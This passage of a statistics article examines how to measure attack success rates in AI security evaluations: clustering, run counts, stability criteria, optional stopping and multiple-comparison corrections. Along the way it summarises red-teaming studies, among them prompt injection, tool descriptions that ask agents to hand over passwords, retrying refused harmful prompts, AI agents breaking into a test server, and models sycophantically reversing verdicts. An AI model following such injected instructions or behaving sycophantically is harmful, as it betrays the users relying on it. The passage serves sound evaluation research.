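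The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, has built software for this type of analysis. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes statistical models with several levels, such as runs within questions, questions within subject areas, and subject areas within a benchmark. These statistical models can handle unequal numbers of runs and, according to the paper, remain stable with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation.

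Luettgau and colleagues object that averaging each case's runs before the analysis discards variation and makes overconfident conclusions more likely. This objection fails for the overall rate in a balanced experiment, because the spread of the 100 case averages already includes the noise that remains after averaging the runs. The objection is correct if researchers instead average over the cases and treat the five run totals as their data. Luettgau and colleagues also infer that two models are equivalent if their intervals overlap completely, but very wide intervals can overlap completely even when the models differ a good deal.

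*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) compares hierarchical models with the cluster bootstrap on an agent benchmark. When the amount of data changed, the hierarchical models' estimates of how much reasoning helped moved a quarter as much as the bootstrap's. The paper also reports that the hierarchical models were less biased on question-answering benchmarks, which matters because a strong prior can make an estimate stable without making it accurate.

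Llewellyn, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable and Practical LLM Security Evaluations via Bayesian Modelling*, adapted the approach to prompt injection. Their attack prompts came from Garak, a tool that scans language models for weaknesses, and many were near-copies of each other. A separate model converted each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and an algorithm grouped similar prompts. The analysis accounted for uncertainty in the number of groups. All prompts in a group shared one success rate, and the overall rate was the average over the groups, so ten near-identical prompts counted no more than one unusual prompt.

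Llewellyn and colleagues sent each prompt to the models 25 times and checked how well their analysis predicted results for prompts not used to fit it. Grouping the prompts improved the predictions for all four attacks on both models in this test. But the comparison was weak, because the alternative analysis gave every prompt the same success rate. An alternative that let the rates vary without grouping the prompts would have been a harder test. When the researchers used their method to compare nine models, some apparent differences between model architectures became less certain.

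Their intervals describe the average over the topics tested. The intervals leave out the uncertainty from the choice of topics, so they are narrower than intervals for prompt injection in general would be.

### The rate on these cases and the rate on cases like them

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the two possible targets separate names. Benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance on all the potential questions similar to those in the set. In a security experiment, these correspond to the attack success rate on the exact cases tested and the rate on all potential cases like them.

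The rate on these exact cases is uncertain only because the model's output varies between runs. The variance between runs of the same case was 0.084 in the undefended arm, so the standard error is √(0.084 / 500), or 1.3 points. The table compares this with the other two calculations for the invented experiment, again with ρ = 0.6 in both arms and no correlation between the arms.

| Calculation | Standard error, no defence | Interval, no defence | Interval for the drop |
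|---|---|---|---|
| These 100 cases | 1.3 points | 27.5% to 32.5% | 6.6 to 13.4 points |
| 500 trials treated as independent | 2.0 points | 26.0% to 34.0% | 4.7 to 15.3 points |
| Cases like these | 3.8 points | 22.6% to 37.4% | 0.1 to 19.9 points |

The first row is correct for testing a patch against 100 known attacks, where every repeated run counts in full as new evidence. A claim about prompt injection in general needs the last row or its paired version. The pooled calculation in the middle row is wrong for both purposes, because its intervals are too wide for the cases tested and too narrow for similar cases.

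According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes work by Keller and colleagues, two language models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The researchers tested 22 language models on three benchmarks. They found that mixed models and simple averages gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy. The mixed models gave narrower intervals but required more assumptions about the data.

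Mixed models also show whether more runs or more questions would help. A group of language models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, one about small tables of data and the other about whether arguments were logically valid. The models answered each table question consistently, but some of those questions were much harder than others. Their answers to the same logic question varied more. Repeated runs would therefore add more information on the logic problems, and new questions would add more on the tables.

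### When three runs agree but there is only one application

The distinction matters for *Specification-Driven Development Benchmark* (Grynets, Kaskun and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether security instructions improve the programs an AI agent writes. The agent built a tennis court booking system three times under each of three conditions, and a hidden suite of 221 tests checked every version.

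| Instructions | Failed tests in three runs | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| No security requirements | 50, 50, 48 | 49.3 |
| General security standard | 42, 43, 42 | 42.3 |
| Security model for this application | 36, 37, 36 | 36.3 |

Grynets and colleagues compare the most frequent counts, which differ from the first condition's by 8 and 14 tests. The largest standard deviation between runs was 0.94 tests, so they conclude that random variation does not explain the improvement.

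For this one application, the conclusion is well supported. The reported standard deviation is slightly too low because it was calculated as if the three runs were the whole population rather than a sample, but correcting it gives only 1.15. The means differ by 7 and 13 tests, with 95% intervals of about 4.6 to 9.4 and 10.6 to 15.4. These intervals assume roughly normal data, and three runs are too few to check that. A permutation test avoids the assumption by trying every way of dividing the six results between two conditions, but there are only 20 ways, so its p-value cannot be below 0.10.

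The experiment provides very little evidence about other applications, since all nine programs implement the same booking system. Low variation between runs means the agent made similar mistakes each time. A hundred more runs would not show whether the instructions help with a payroll system.

Counting the 221 tests as independent evidence would not fix this. One missing rule in a program can cause several tests to fail, and 8 of the 14 avoided failures belong to a single category, business logic. Even if the tests were independent, an unpaired comparison of 50 failures with 36 would give a p-value of 0.09, and comparing 50 with 42 would give 0.35. Grynets and colleagues acknowledge that three runs are few and that results from a single application may not generalise.

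### Thousands of trials from a few tasks

In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) had similarly structured data but analysed it by task. They studied whether language models write safer code if they see security tests beforehand or get feedback from failed ones. Their 2,705 trajectories, each the record of one attempt to write a program, came from only 31 programming tasks, repeated five times with several models and up to seven methods.

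For each comparison, the researchers averaged the results of each task's repeated runs and then applied a sign-flip test. If two methods are equally good, each task's difference is as likely to be positive as negative. The test goes through every combination of signs and counts how often the average difference is at least as large as the observed one. Each benchmark had 9 or 11 tasks. Tasks on which the methods tie don't affect the p-value, so at least six tasks have to differ before it can fall below 0.05, however many times the researchers repeat each task. After a correction for the number of comparisons, the smallest p-value was 0.125.

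So none of the comparisons was significant, although some effects look large. Showing the models all the visible tests in advance raised the rate of working, secure programs by an average of 19.3 points and helped in seven of nine combinations of benchmark and model. In another comparison, feedback repaired 80 of 465 programs and broke none that had worked. If the 465 pairs were independent, McNemar's test would give a p-value below 10⁻²³. But they were not independent, because the same task could supply repairs in all five repetitions and for several models. The models also got feedback only after failing a visible test, so there were few chances to break a working program.

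The 80 repairs show that feedback can fix insecure code, but how often it would do so on new tasks is uncertain. With 9 or 11 tasks per benchmark, the study could easily have missed a real average effect.

### Matching the numerator to the denominator

The unit of analysis is what a study counts as one observation, such as a prompt, a response or a task. Kaur describes how a published result can mix up two of these units, using the model card (a developer's public description of a model) for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 test prompts, so the scoring covered 1,640 responses. The reported count of four is the number of prompts for which Claude 2 gave a response that was judged more harmful than a standard refusal.

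The rate per prompt is 4 in 328, or 1.2%, with an exact 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. Dividing the four prompts by the 1,640 responses would give 0.24%, but that mixes two units. The rate per response matters more to users because they receive individual responses, but Kaur points out that nobody can calculate it from the card. If one harmful response was enough for a prompt to count, the four prompts could have produced from 4 to 20 harmful responses, or 0.2% to 1.2% of all responses.

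The card also reports that one of the four prompts disrupted the model in about half of its sampled responses, far above the overall rate. This is what one would expect if responses to the same prompt are correlated. Publishing the number of harmful responses for each prompt would let readers calculate both rates and estimate ρ.

### When to repeat and when to add cases

Repeated runs are the right choice if researchers want to know how reliable each attack is. In *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, write 384 attacks and ran each one 50 times against a second copy of the model. Most attacks rarely worked, but a smaller group succeeded much more often. A single attempt per attack would not have reliably separated the two groups, because weak attacks sometimes succeed and strong ones sometimes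 fail.

They then searched for pairs of similarly worded attacks with very different success rates and gave these pairs to the model as examples of what works. These pairs improved the model's attacks more than pairs chosen from single attempts did. Fifty runs are enough to tell strong attacks from weak ones but not to rank those with similar success rates, because an attack that succeeds in 25 of the 50 runs has a Wilson interval from 37% to 63%.

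Most of those 19,200 trials added little information about the overall success rate. If ρ were 0.6, all 19,200 would give about as much information as 630 independent trials. When Freenor and colleagues planned the study, they used the formula for a margin of 5 points to choose the number of attacks. The usual mistake is to use it to choose the total number of trials.

If the goal is the rate on cases like these, the best number of runs depends on how much a new case costs compared with another run of an existing one. For a fixed budget, the variance is smallest when:

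runs per case = √((1 − ρ) / ρ × cost of a new case / cost of one run)

If a new case costs as much as 25 runs because an expert has to write and check it, about four runs per case are best at ρ = 0.6, and 15 are best at ρ = 0.1. If a new case costs no more than a run, as it might when a program generates it, one run per case is best at ρ = 0.6. Researchers would still need to run some cases twice, because they can't estimate ρ from single runs. They should also check that the repeats share only the case, since a common random seed can make runs more alike than they would be in normal use.

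## How many runs make a result stable?

A result has enough runs when its confidence interval is narrow enough for the decision at hand and the runs vary in everything that would vary in practice. No fixed number guarantees this. Three runs can be enough to settle the verdict on most prompts, while 100 can be too few to compare two models. Many published stability checks test a weaker condition, and some would pass with any data.

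### Four stability criteria

A stability criterion is a rule for deciding how many runs are enough. One common rule compares small samples with a larger set. For example, researchers collect 20 trials per prompt, treat the majority verdict as correct, and count how often smaller samples give the same verdict. Another is to track the running mean, the average of all runs so far, until it stays within a chosen tolerance of the final average.

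Researchers in agent-based modelling, who simulate large numbers of interacting individuals, often add runs until the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of the results divided by their mean) stabilises. The remaining option is to set a target width for the confidence interval and calculate the number of trials from it, as described earlier.

The table applies these rules to the five undefended runs used earlier, with success rates of 27%, 33%, 30%, 28% and 32%. The last column covers only the variation between runs of the same 100 cases.

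| Runs so far | Latest run | Running mean | Coefficient of variation | Margin of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 27.0% | – | – |
| 2 | 33% | 30.0% | 0.141 | ±38.1 points |
| 3 | 30% | 30.0% | 0.100 | ±7.5 points |
| 4 | 28% | 29.5% | 0.090 | ±4.2 points |
| 5 | 32% | 30.0% | 0.085 | ±3.2 points |

With a tolerance of one point, the running mean is stable after two runs. At that stage the interval is too wide to be useful, and the mean is close to its final value by luck.

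Once the coefficient of variation has settled, researchers know how much single runs differ, but the precision of the mean also depends on the number of runs. The coefficient also works badly for rare successes. For single trials it equals √((1 − p)/p), where p is the success rate, so it is 1.5 at a rate of 30% and 9.9 at 1%. If no attack has succeeded yet, the coefficient is undefined because the standard deviation and the mean are both zero.

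### How many trials a single prompt needs

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often a model's refusals change when someone sends the same request again. The study tested four small open models on 876 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench. Each model received every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Temperature controls how random the output is, and at zero the model always picks its most probable next word. A seed is the number that starts a random number generator. A judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

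Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received at least two different labels across the 20 responses. For Llama 3.1 8B only, Larsen also calculated how often a smaller sample gives the same majority label as the full set, which is five responses at a single temperature or 20 when temperatures are mixed.

| Trials per prompt | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
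| 1 | 98.7% | 95.1% | 92.8% | 90.3% | 92.5% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 97.4% | 96.0% | 94.8% | 95.1% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96.3% |
| 10 | – | – | – | – | 97.8% |
| 20 | – | – | – | – | 100% |

Larsen recommends one trial per prompt at temperature zero, three at low temperatures, more at higher ones and ten when mixing temperatures. This is better than using the same number for every setting, because more random output needs more trials.

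These numbers apply when researchers need a verdict on each prompt. Estimating the average over all prompts takes fewer trials, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. For example, Llama complied fully in 5.9% of its responses. One pass over 876 prompts measures a rate that low with a standard error of at most 0.8 percentage points, even though many individual verdicts would change in a second pass.

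A majority label can also hide a weakness. A prompt that the model refuses 12 times and answers 8 times counts as refused, but an attacker who retries will soon succeed. For the 454 combinations of prompt and model with at least one full compliance, Larsen estimated that an attacker would need a median of two queries. This group mostly excludes combinations in which the model complies very rarely, so the median describes those in which it complies more often.

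Some of the changes came from the judge. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 gave the same text five times for 154 prompts, and the judge still labelled nine of those prompts inconsistently. For Llama this happened with one prompt in 643. Repeating only the judge's verdict on stored responses measures this noise separately and takes little compute.

The share of prompts whose labels change between trials also grows with the number of trials. If a model complies with a prompt 5% of the time and otherwise refuses, there is a 23% chance of seeing both outcomes in five trials and a 64% chance in 20. A study with 20 trials per prompt will therefore report more instability than one with five, even on the same model.

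### Criteria that pass for any data

The 100% entries in Larsen's table are true by definition, as the paper notes, because they compare the five trials with themselves. Larsen aims for more than 97% agreement and finds that three trials fall short at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, so the target "requires the full five-seed set". But five trials would have met any target, so the data show only that three are too few by this standard, not that five are enough.

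Comparing a small sample with a larger set that includes it makes the sample look more stable than it is. Suppose a model is equally likely to refuse or comply with a prompt. A single trial agrees with the majority of five 69% of the time, three trials agree 81% of the time, and five always agree. Agreement rises only because the samples make up more of the five, since there is no correct verdict to converge on. For a prompt with a 30% chance of compliance, two separate sets of five trials would give the same majority only 73% of the time. A fair check therefore compares the sample with fresh trials.

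A rule based on the running mean has a similar flaw. Each new trial changes the mean by:

change = (new result − previous mean) / number of trials

Each trial scores zero or one, so the 100th trial can move the mean by at most one percentage point. A rule that stops when the latest trial moves the mean by less than a point will therefore always be met by trial 101. But at a success rate of 30%, the standard error after 100 independent trials is still 4.6 points.

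*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) reports two such problems in its own study. Sarkar asked language models to list the rules and conditions in a prompt, a task unrelated to security, and repeated each request two to five times. For each of 98 combinations of prompt and model, Sarkar counted the listed items and looked for the smallest number of runs after which the running mean stayed close to the final mean.

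The running mean after the last run is the final mean, so every combination meets the criterion by then, and the result "did not stabilise" was impossible. In 48 of the 98 combinations, the criterion was met only at the last run. Sarkar's minimum remedy is to count these cases as undecided, as a medical study does with patients who are still alive when it ends.

The other problem was that the program used a tolerance of 0.05 items instead of the documented 5% of the final mean. The means ranged from 5.3 to 18.0 items, so 5% would have allowed a gap of roughly 0.3 to 0.9 items. With whole-number counts and at most five runs, two different running means always differ by at least 0.05, so the program required almost exact equality. Under its rule, 50 combinations were stable before their last run, compared with 80 under the documented rule. Sarkar concludes that the design cannot support any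 claim that a certain number of reruns is enough.

The same ambiguity would greatly affect how many trials are needed to estimate an attack success rate. With a true rate of 30%, a margin of one percentage point needs about 8,100 independent trials, and a margin of 5% of the rate needs about 3,600. With a true rate of 1%, the corresponding numbers are about 380 and 152,000. A paper that describes its results as "within 5%" should state what the 5% is a percentage of.

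Stable values for single models don't guarantee a stable ranking. When Sarkar resampled the prompts, the least consistent of eight models stayed last in 99% of the resampled data sets. The top two each kept their place in 68%, and the middle four in 27% to 48%. The model in first place had been tested on only three prompts. More runs of those three prompts would have done little to stabilize the ranking, and four of the eight models can no longer be run because the provider withdrew them within ten weeks.

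### A ninefold fall that any ten runs would show

Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, used a larger set of runs to justify a count of ten. Their tool, SimpleAudit, is for organisations that must compare models in a language or field without a safety benchmark. One language model questions the target over several turns, and another grades the conversation. The grades are converted to a scale from 0 to 100. To check stability, they ran eight Norwegian scenarios ten times.

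Gautam and colleagues took random subsets of one to nine runs and measured how far each subset's average was from the average of all ten runs. For models with their safety training intact, the mean gap fell from 8.3 points with one run to 0.9 points with nine. They conclude that scores are stable to within about one point after ten runs.

If the subsets never contain the same run twice, arithmetic alone produces this fall. Let m be the average of all ten runs and x the one run left out. The average of the other nine is (10m − x)/9, so:

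average of nine − m = (m − x) / 9

The gap for a single run is the distance between x and m. The gap for nine runs is exactly one ninth of that, however much the scores vary, and 8.3 divided by 9 is 0.92. If the subsets could contain the same run several times, as in a standard bootstrap, the gap would have fallen only about threefold, to 2.8 points. The reported numbers therefore suggest sampling without repeats. Two curves for a score from Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic, also fall about ninefold. However, the curve for another Petri score falls only about fourfold, which sampling without repeats does not explain, so the sampling method remains uncertain.

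The single-run gap of 8.3 points shows how much the runs vary, so the table uses it to estimate the average distance from the true mean, which is the value that an unlimited number of runs would give. The gaps for three and five runs are calculated for sampling without repeats.

| Runs | Average gap to the ten-run mean | Average gap to the true mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 points | 8.7 points |
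| 3 | 4.2 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 0 | 2.8 |

If the scores are roughly normal, a mean gap of 8.3 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 11 points between runs. The standard error of the mean of ten runs is then 11 / √10, or about 3.5 points, and the 95% interval extends almost 8 points in each direction, far more than the one point suggested by the curve.

These figures are for single scenarios, and an average over many scenarios varies less. In a larger test with 36 scenarios, two sizes of the Norwegian model Borealis had standard deviations of 4.4 and 5.0 points between runs. With ten runs each, the standard errors are 1.4 and 1.6 points, and the standard error of the difference is 2.1 points. The larger version scored 1.4 points higher, which could easily be chance, and Gautam and colleagues treat it that way. Borealis beat Google's Gemma 3 by 6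 to 14 points at the three larger sizes. If Gemma's scores vary about as much, ten runs are enough to detect those differences on these scenarios.

### Why a rate near zero looks stable too early

If an attack has a true success rate of 1%, there is a 60% chance that the first 50 independent trials contain no success. The running mean and standard deviation then stay at zero throughout, so the result passes any stability check that sets a tolerance for their variation or compares smaller samples with the full set. However, by the rule of three, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate is still about 6%.

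The first success makes the result look less stable, although the estimate has improved. If it comes on trial 60, the measured success rate jumps from 0% to 1.7% and then slowly declines until the next success. A team that stops running trials once the measured rate is flat will often stop before this jump and report a rate of zero.

Stopping each arm of an experiment once its success rate looks stable can distort a comparison. If stability is judged by an absolute tolerance, an arm with few successful attacks meets the criterion sooner than one with many. The defended system therefore tends to get fewer trials, which makes its rare failures easier to miss. Giving both arms the same number of trials, fixed beforehand, avoids this problem.

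A program that stops once the confidence interval reaches a target width can still stop too early if the interval is unsuitable. The Wald interval has zero width as long as no attack succeeds, so a program that uses it could stop after the first trial. With the 95% Wilson interval and a target width of 10 percentage points, the program would stop after 35 trials if no attack succeeded, and it would report a range from 0% to 9.9%.

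### When later runs differ from earlier ones

These calculations assume that the success rate stays constant throughout the experiment. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026) shows what can happen when it doesn't. Four language models each tried 100 times to break into the same deliberately vulnerable server, with three services to attack. The instructions described the work as an authorised security test. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite broke into all three services in 85 runs, Claude Sonnet 4 in 61, GPT-4o-mini in 56 and a small Qwen model in 25.

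Erdem chose 100 runs to limit cost and time and calculated the precision afterwards, which is sensible when a budget determines the sample size. At a success rate near 50%, the Wilson interval extends about 10 percentage points in each direction. Erdem recommends at least 30 runs per model for future studies but notes that this is enough only to detect large differences. With 30 independent trials per arm, the power to detect a fall from 30% to 20% would be about 14%.

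One of the attacks was SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a website's input. Claude succeeded in 84% of the first 50 runs and 54% of the next 50. A study that stopped after the first 50 runs would have reported 84% with a Wilson interval from 71% to 92%, and the later 54% is far below that range. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference (p = 0.002).

An early draft of Erdem's paper reported that Claude randomly refused to attack in 42% of runs. Erdem then checked the logs, found no refusals by any of the four models, and withdrew the claim. The draft had counted server errors as refusals. An overload at Anthropic had caused 91 of the 1,135 requests to Claude to return errors, and Erdem's program did not retry them.

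More runs on the same night would not have removed this error. Erdem tested the models one after another over 60 hours, so an outage could affect one model and not the others. Alternating single runs of each model or arm spreads such disturbances over both sides of a comparison. Plotting the results in run order, as Erdem did, helps reveal any that remain.

### When every rerun is identical

Runs can agree perfectly because they share a hidden setting. In Python, for example, a number called the hash seed affects the order in which a program goes through some collections of items. If a program stores an agent's tools in such a collection, the seed can determine the order in which the model receives them. Bounite and Iklassov (2026) found that reruns under one hash seed were identical, but another seed changed up to 17% of the verdicts.

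If every run used the same seed, the result would meet every criterion in this section after the second run, because the running mean would not change, the coefficient of variation would be zero, and the interval for the variation between runs would have zero width. The result would still be specific to one arbitrary order of tools, and more runs with that seed would never reveal this.

Averaging over several tool orders reduces the uncertainty. Suppose the order of tools shifts the attack success rate with a standard deviation of 3 points, and runs under the same order vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. The average of five runs has a standard error of √(3² + 2²/5), or 3.1 points, if they all use one order, and √((3² + 2²)/5), or 1.6 points, if each uses a different random order. Using the same set of orders in both arms also allows a paired comparison.

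Stored files can also make runs depend on one another. Erdem's agents used sqlmap, a program that searches websites for SQL injection flaws and saves what it finds. The saved results were not deleted between runs, so 398 of the 400 runs could reuse an earlier search. Erdem estimates that this saved 5 to 30 seconds per run and did not change the number of steps. In an experiment that measures whether an agent finds a flaw at all, saved results could make later runs succeed because an earlier one did.

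### Rates that depend on the number of runs

Some benchmarks combine several runs into one verdict, so adding runs changes the quantity being measured. *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 212 tasks that contain a security risk, such as a tool description with an instruction to hand over passwords. Each agent attempts every task four times, and the task counts as compromised if programs find that harm occurred in any run.

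By this measure, Claude Opus 4.8 in the coding tool Claude Code caused harm on 20.9% of the eligible tasks. A fifth run of the same tasks could raise that figure but not lower it. For the defended system in the invented experiment, an average success rate of 20% per trial would become between 20% and 59% under the same rule, depending on how much the cases differ. A four-run rate is therefore comparable only with other four-run rates.

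The set of eligible tasks also depends on the number of runs. The benchmark pairs each risky task with a harmless version to exclude agents that avoid harm only because they are incompetent. A task counts only if the agent completes the harmless version in all four attempts. More attempts would give each agent more chances to fail, so the comparison would include fewer tasks.

Researchers can estimate how often verdicts change between runs by repeating only a subset of cases, which takes fewer runs than repeating them all. *SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks hidden in skills, which are packages of instructions and files that extend what an agent can do. Its main results come from one run of each of 155 cases, with repeated runs on a stratified subset of 60.

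However, repeats cannot make up for a limited number of cases. The coding agent Codex with GPT-5.4 had an attack success rate of 44.5%, or 69 of 155 cases, which gives a Wilson interval from 37% to 52%. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the 155 cases come from only 47 original tasks.

### Stopping when the result is significant

Researchers who check their results as they arrive may be tempted to stop once the difference becomes significant. This is called optional stopping, and it produces extra false positives because each look at the data is another chance for the p-value to fall below 0.05, even if the defence does nothing.

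Peter Armitage and colleagues calculated the effect in 1969. The figures below assume that each look adds the same number of new, independent trials.

| Looks at the data | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |

If researchers can test for significance an unlimited number of times as runs accumulate, they are certain to get a false positive eventually. Experiments that stop as soon as a result is significant also overestimate real effects, because they have fewer runs.

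The simplest remedy is to fix the number of trials in advance and test once. Teams that want the option of stopping early can use a stricter p-value threshold at each look. Stuart Pocock's method (1977) uses the same threshold every time, about 0.016 for five looks. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's method (1979) starts with an extremely strict threshold and loosens it at each look, ending close to the usual 0.05 (about 0.041 for five looks).

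Both methods keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%, but both can require more trials than a single test if the experiment runs to the end. For the drop from 30% to 20%, a single test needs 294 trials per arm, while Pocock's method needs up to 361 and O'Brien and Fleming's up to 302. O'Brien and Fleming's method is usually the better choice for a security team because it adds few trials and ends the experiment early only if the result is overwhelming.

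These thresholds require a team to plan when it will look at the data. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that stays valid no matter when or how often someone looks, but each interval is wider than an ordinary one. Stopping when an interval reaches a target width is less harmful than stopping at significance, because the width does not depend directly on which arm is ahead. A team that adds runs "until the result is stable" should still write down its stopping rule first, because otherwise it can keep adding runs until the result is favourable and then call it stable.

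### Repeating only some of the runs

Rerunning only the failed cases, or only the successful ones, also biases the result. In the invented experiment, with an intra-cluster correlation of 0.6, an attack that failed once against the undefended system has a 12% chance of succeeding on a second try. If researchers retry every failure and count any success, the measured rate rises from 30% to 38.4%. If they retry only the successes and count only those that succeed again, the rate falls to 21.6%.

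Either rule can be reasonable if it applies to both arms and the paper reports it. The first measures success within two attempts, and the second measures repeatable success. Using different rules for the two arms biases the comparison. If a team retries failed attacks on the undefended system but not on the defended one, a defence that does nothing appears to lower the success rate by more than 8 points.

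Experiments also need a rule for technical failures. Rerunning a trial after a lost connection is harmless if the failure is unrelated to the outcome. *V3AST-Bench* repeats attempts that exceed its limit of 15 minutes per user message until it has four valid runs, so its rates describe only attempts that finish in time. If agents tend to run out of time when they notice a risk and investigate it, replacing those attempts would make the agents appear less cautious than they are.

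Keeping the failed runs can be just as misleading. Erdem counts all 100 of Claude's runs, which gives a full success rate of 61%, and argues that the outage does not bias this estimate because the outage was unrelated to the model's behaviour. But all 58 runs without an overload error succeeded fully, compared with only three of the 42 runs that had at least one. The 61% reflects Claude's performance on an overloaded service on one night, and is far too low as an estimate of what the model can do when the service works.

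Bounite and Iklassov report that crashed runs were counted as secure. An attack cannot succeed if the agent stops working, so an automatic check for harm alone will record a crash as a successful defence. Suppose a defence makes a third of all trials crash and otherwise has no effect. The attack success rate then falls from 30% to 20%, the same improvement as in the invented experiment, and more runs would reproduce the drop. Counting crashes separately in each arm would expose the problem, as would checking how often the agent completes the user's task.

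## When must results be corrected for many comparisons?

Researchers should correct for multiple comparisons when one false positive among several tests would lead to a wrong claim. If they run 18 independent tests at the 5% level and none of the effects is real, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^18, or about 60%.

The best of many results also tends to look impressive. Suppose a team tests 18 defences that do nothing, running 100 independent trials of each against attacks with a true success rate of 30%. The lowest of the 18 measured rates will average about 22%. If the team publishes only that one, readers see nearly the same drop as in the invented experiment.

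Statisticians call such a set of tests a family. The family-wise error rate is the chance of at least one false positive in the family. A correction lowers this rate by requiring stronger evidence in each test.

### Three corrections on one list of p-values

In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026), six models judged whether 200 hotel reviews were truthful or deceptive. In one condition, a simulated user then contradicted each verdict. This raised the share of "truthful" verdicts in all six models, and Jittham tested each rise separately. The table sorts the reported p-values and compares each with its threshold under three corrections.

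| Rank | Model | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DeepSeek V3 | 0.002 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| 2 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.003 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| 3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.012 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| 4 | DeepSeek R1 | 0.015 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| 5 | o3 | 0.029 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| 6 | GPT-4.1 | 0.126 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |
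| | Significant results | 5 uncorrected | 2 | 4 | 5 |

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. Olive Dunn worked it out in 1961 from an inequality by Carlo Bonferroni. Here, the threshold for each p-value is 0.05 / 6, or about 0.0083.

Sture Holm's 1979 method first compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 / 6. If it passes, the method compares the next smallest with 0.05 / 5, then the next with 0.05 / 4, and so on. It stops at the first p-value that fails, and that result and all remaining ones count as non-significant. In this list, it stops at o3.

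Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg's 1995 method compares the p-value at rank i with a threshold of i × 0.05 / 6. The researcher finds the highest rank whose p-value is at or below its threshold, which is rank 5 here. Every result up to that rank is significant, even one that misses its own threshold.

Bonferroni and Holm keep the family-wise error rate at or below 5%. Benjamini-Hochberg controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the significant results. This method suits a team that screens hundreds of attack prompts and will retest the promising ones, because a few false leads do little harm. Holm is better for a paper in which each significant result is a separate claim.

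Holm's result is fragile in this example. Some of the printed p-values do not match the printed percentages, and recalculating them with the same test gives 0.0127 for both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. This is just above Holm's third threshold of 0.0125, so only two results would remain significant. The other two corrections would still leave two and five significant results, respectively.

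Statistical software often adjusts the p-values instead of the threshold. Bonferroni multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. With six tests, Holm multiplies the smallest p-value by six, the next by five and so on. If an adjusted value is lower than the one before it, Holm raises it to match. The reader then compares the adjusted values with 0.05.

### Why Bonferroni works for related tests

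Tests in one study usually share models, attack cases or an undefended arm, so their errors are related. The Bonferroni correction remains valid because the chance of at least one false positive cannot exceed the sum of the separate tests' chances, however the tests are related. For 18 tests at a level of 0.05 / 18 each, that sum is at most 5%.

If false positives tend to occur together, the chance of at least one is lower than the sum of their individual chances. For example, when 18 useless defences share one undefended arm, the uncorrected chance of at least one false positive is about 40%, compared with 60% for independent tests. If all 18 tests always give the same result, the chance is 5% without any correction. Bonferroni would lower it to 0.28%, which is safe but wastes power.

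Holm's method is never weaker than Bonferroni's, because its first threshold is the same and all later ones are looser. It also keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, however the tests depend on one another. Suppose that k of the m tests have no real effect. Before Holm's method declares the first of these k significant, it can have declared at most the other m − k significant. At least k tests therefore remain, so the threshold is at most 0.05 / k. The chance that any of these k p-values falls below 0.05 / k is at most k × 0.05 / k, or 5%.

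The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure guarantees a false discovery rate of at most 5% only if the tests are independent or positively related in certain ways. In 2001, Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli published a version that allows any dependence between tests. It divides every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of tests. For six tests the divisor is 2.45, and only two of Jittham's results would remain significant.

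### Eighteen planned comparisons

*Mind the GAP* used Bonferroni to test how an operator's standing instructions affect an agent's behaviour. Six models faced jailbreak attempts in fields such as finance and law, each under neutral instructions, instructions that stressed safety and instructions that encouraged tool use. The researchers recorded how often each model avoided every forbidden tool call, such as a query for protected patient records. They planned to compare the three kinds of instructions in pairs for each model, which made 18 comparisons and gave a corrected significance threshold of 0.0028.

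All 18 differences were significant at the 5% level, and 16 remained significant after a Bonferroni correction. The other two compare neutral with tool-encouraging instructions, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (p = 0.007) and Kimi K2.5 (p = 0.017). Both would have remained significant under Holm's method, which gives the same protection against false positives. After the 16 smaller p-values pass, Holm's threshold is 0.05 / 2 for 0.007 and 0.05 for 0.017.

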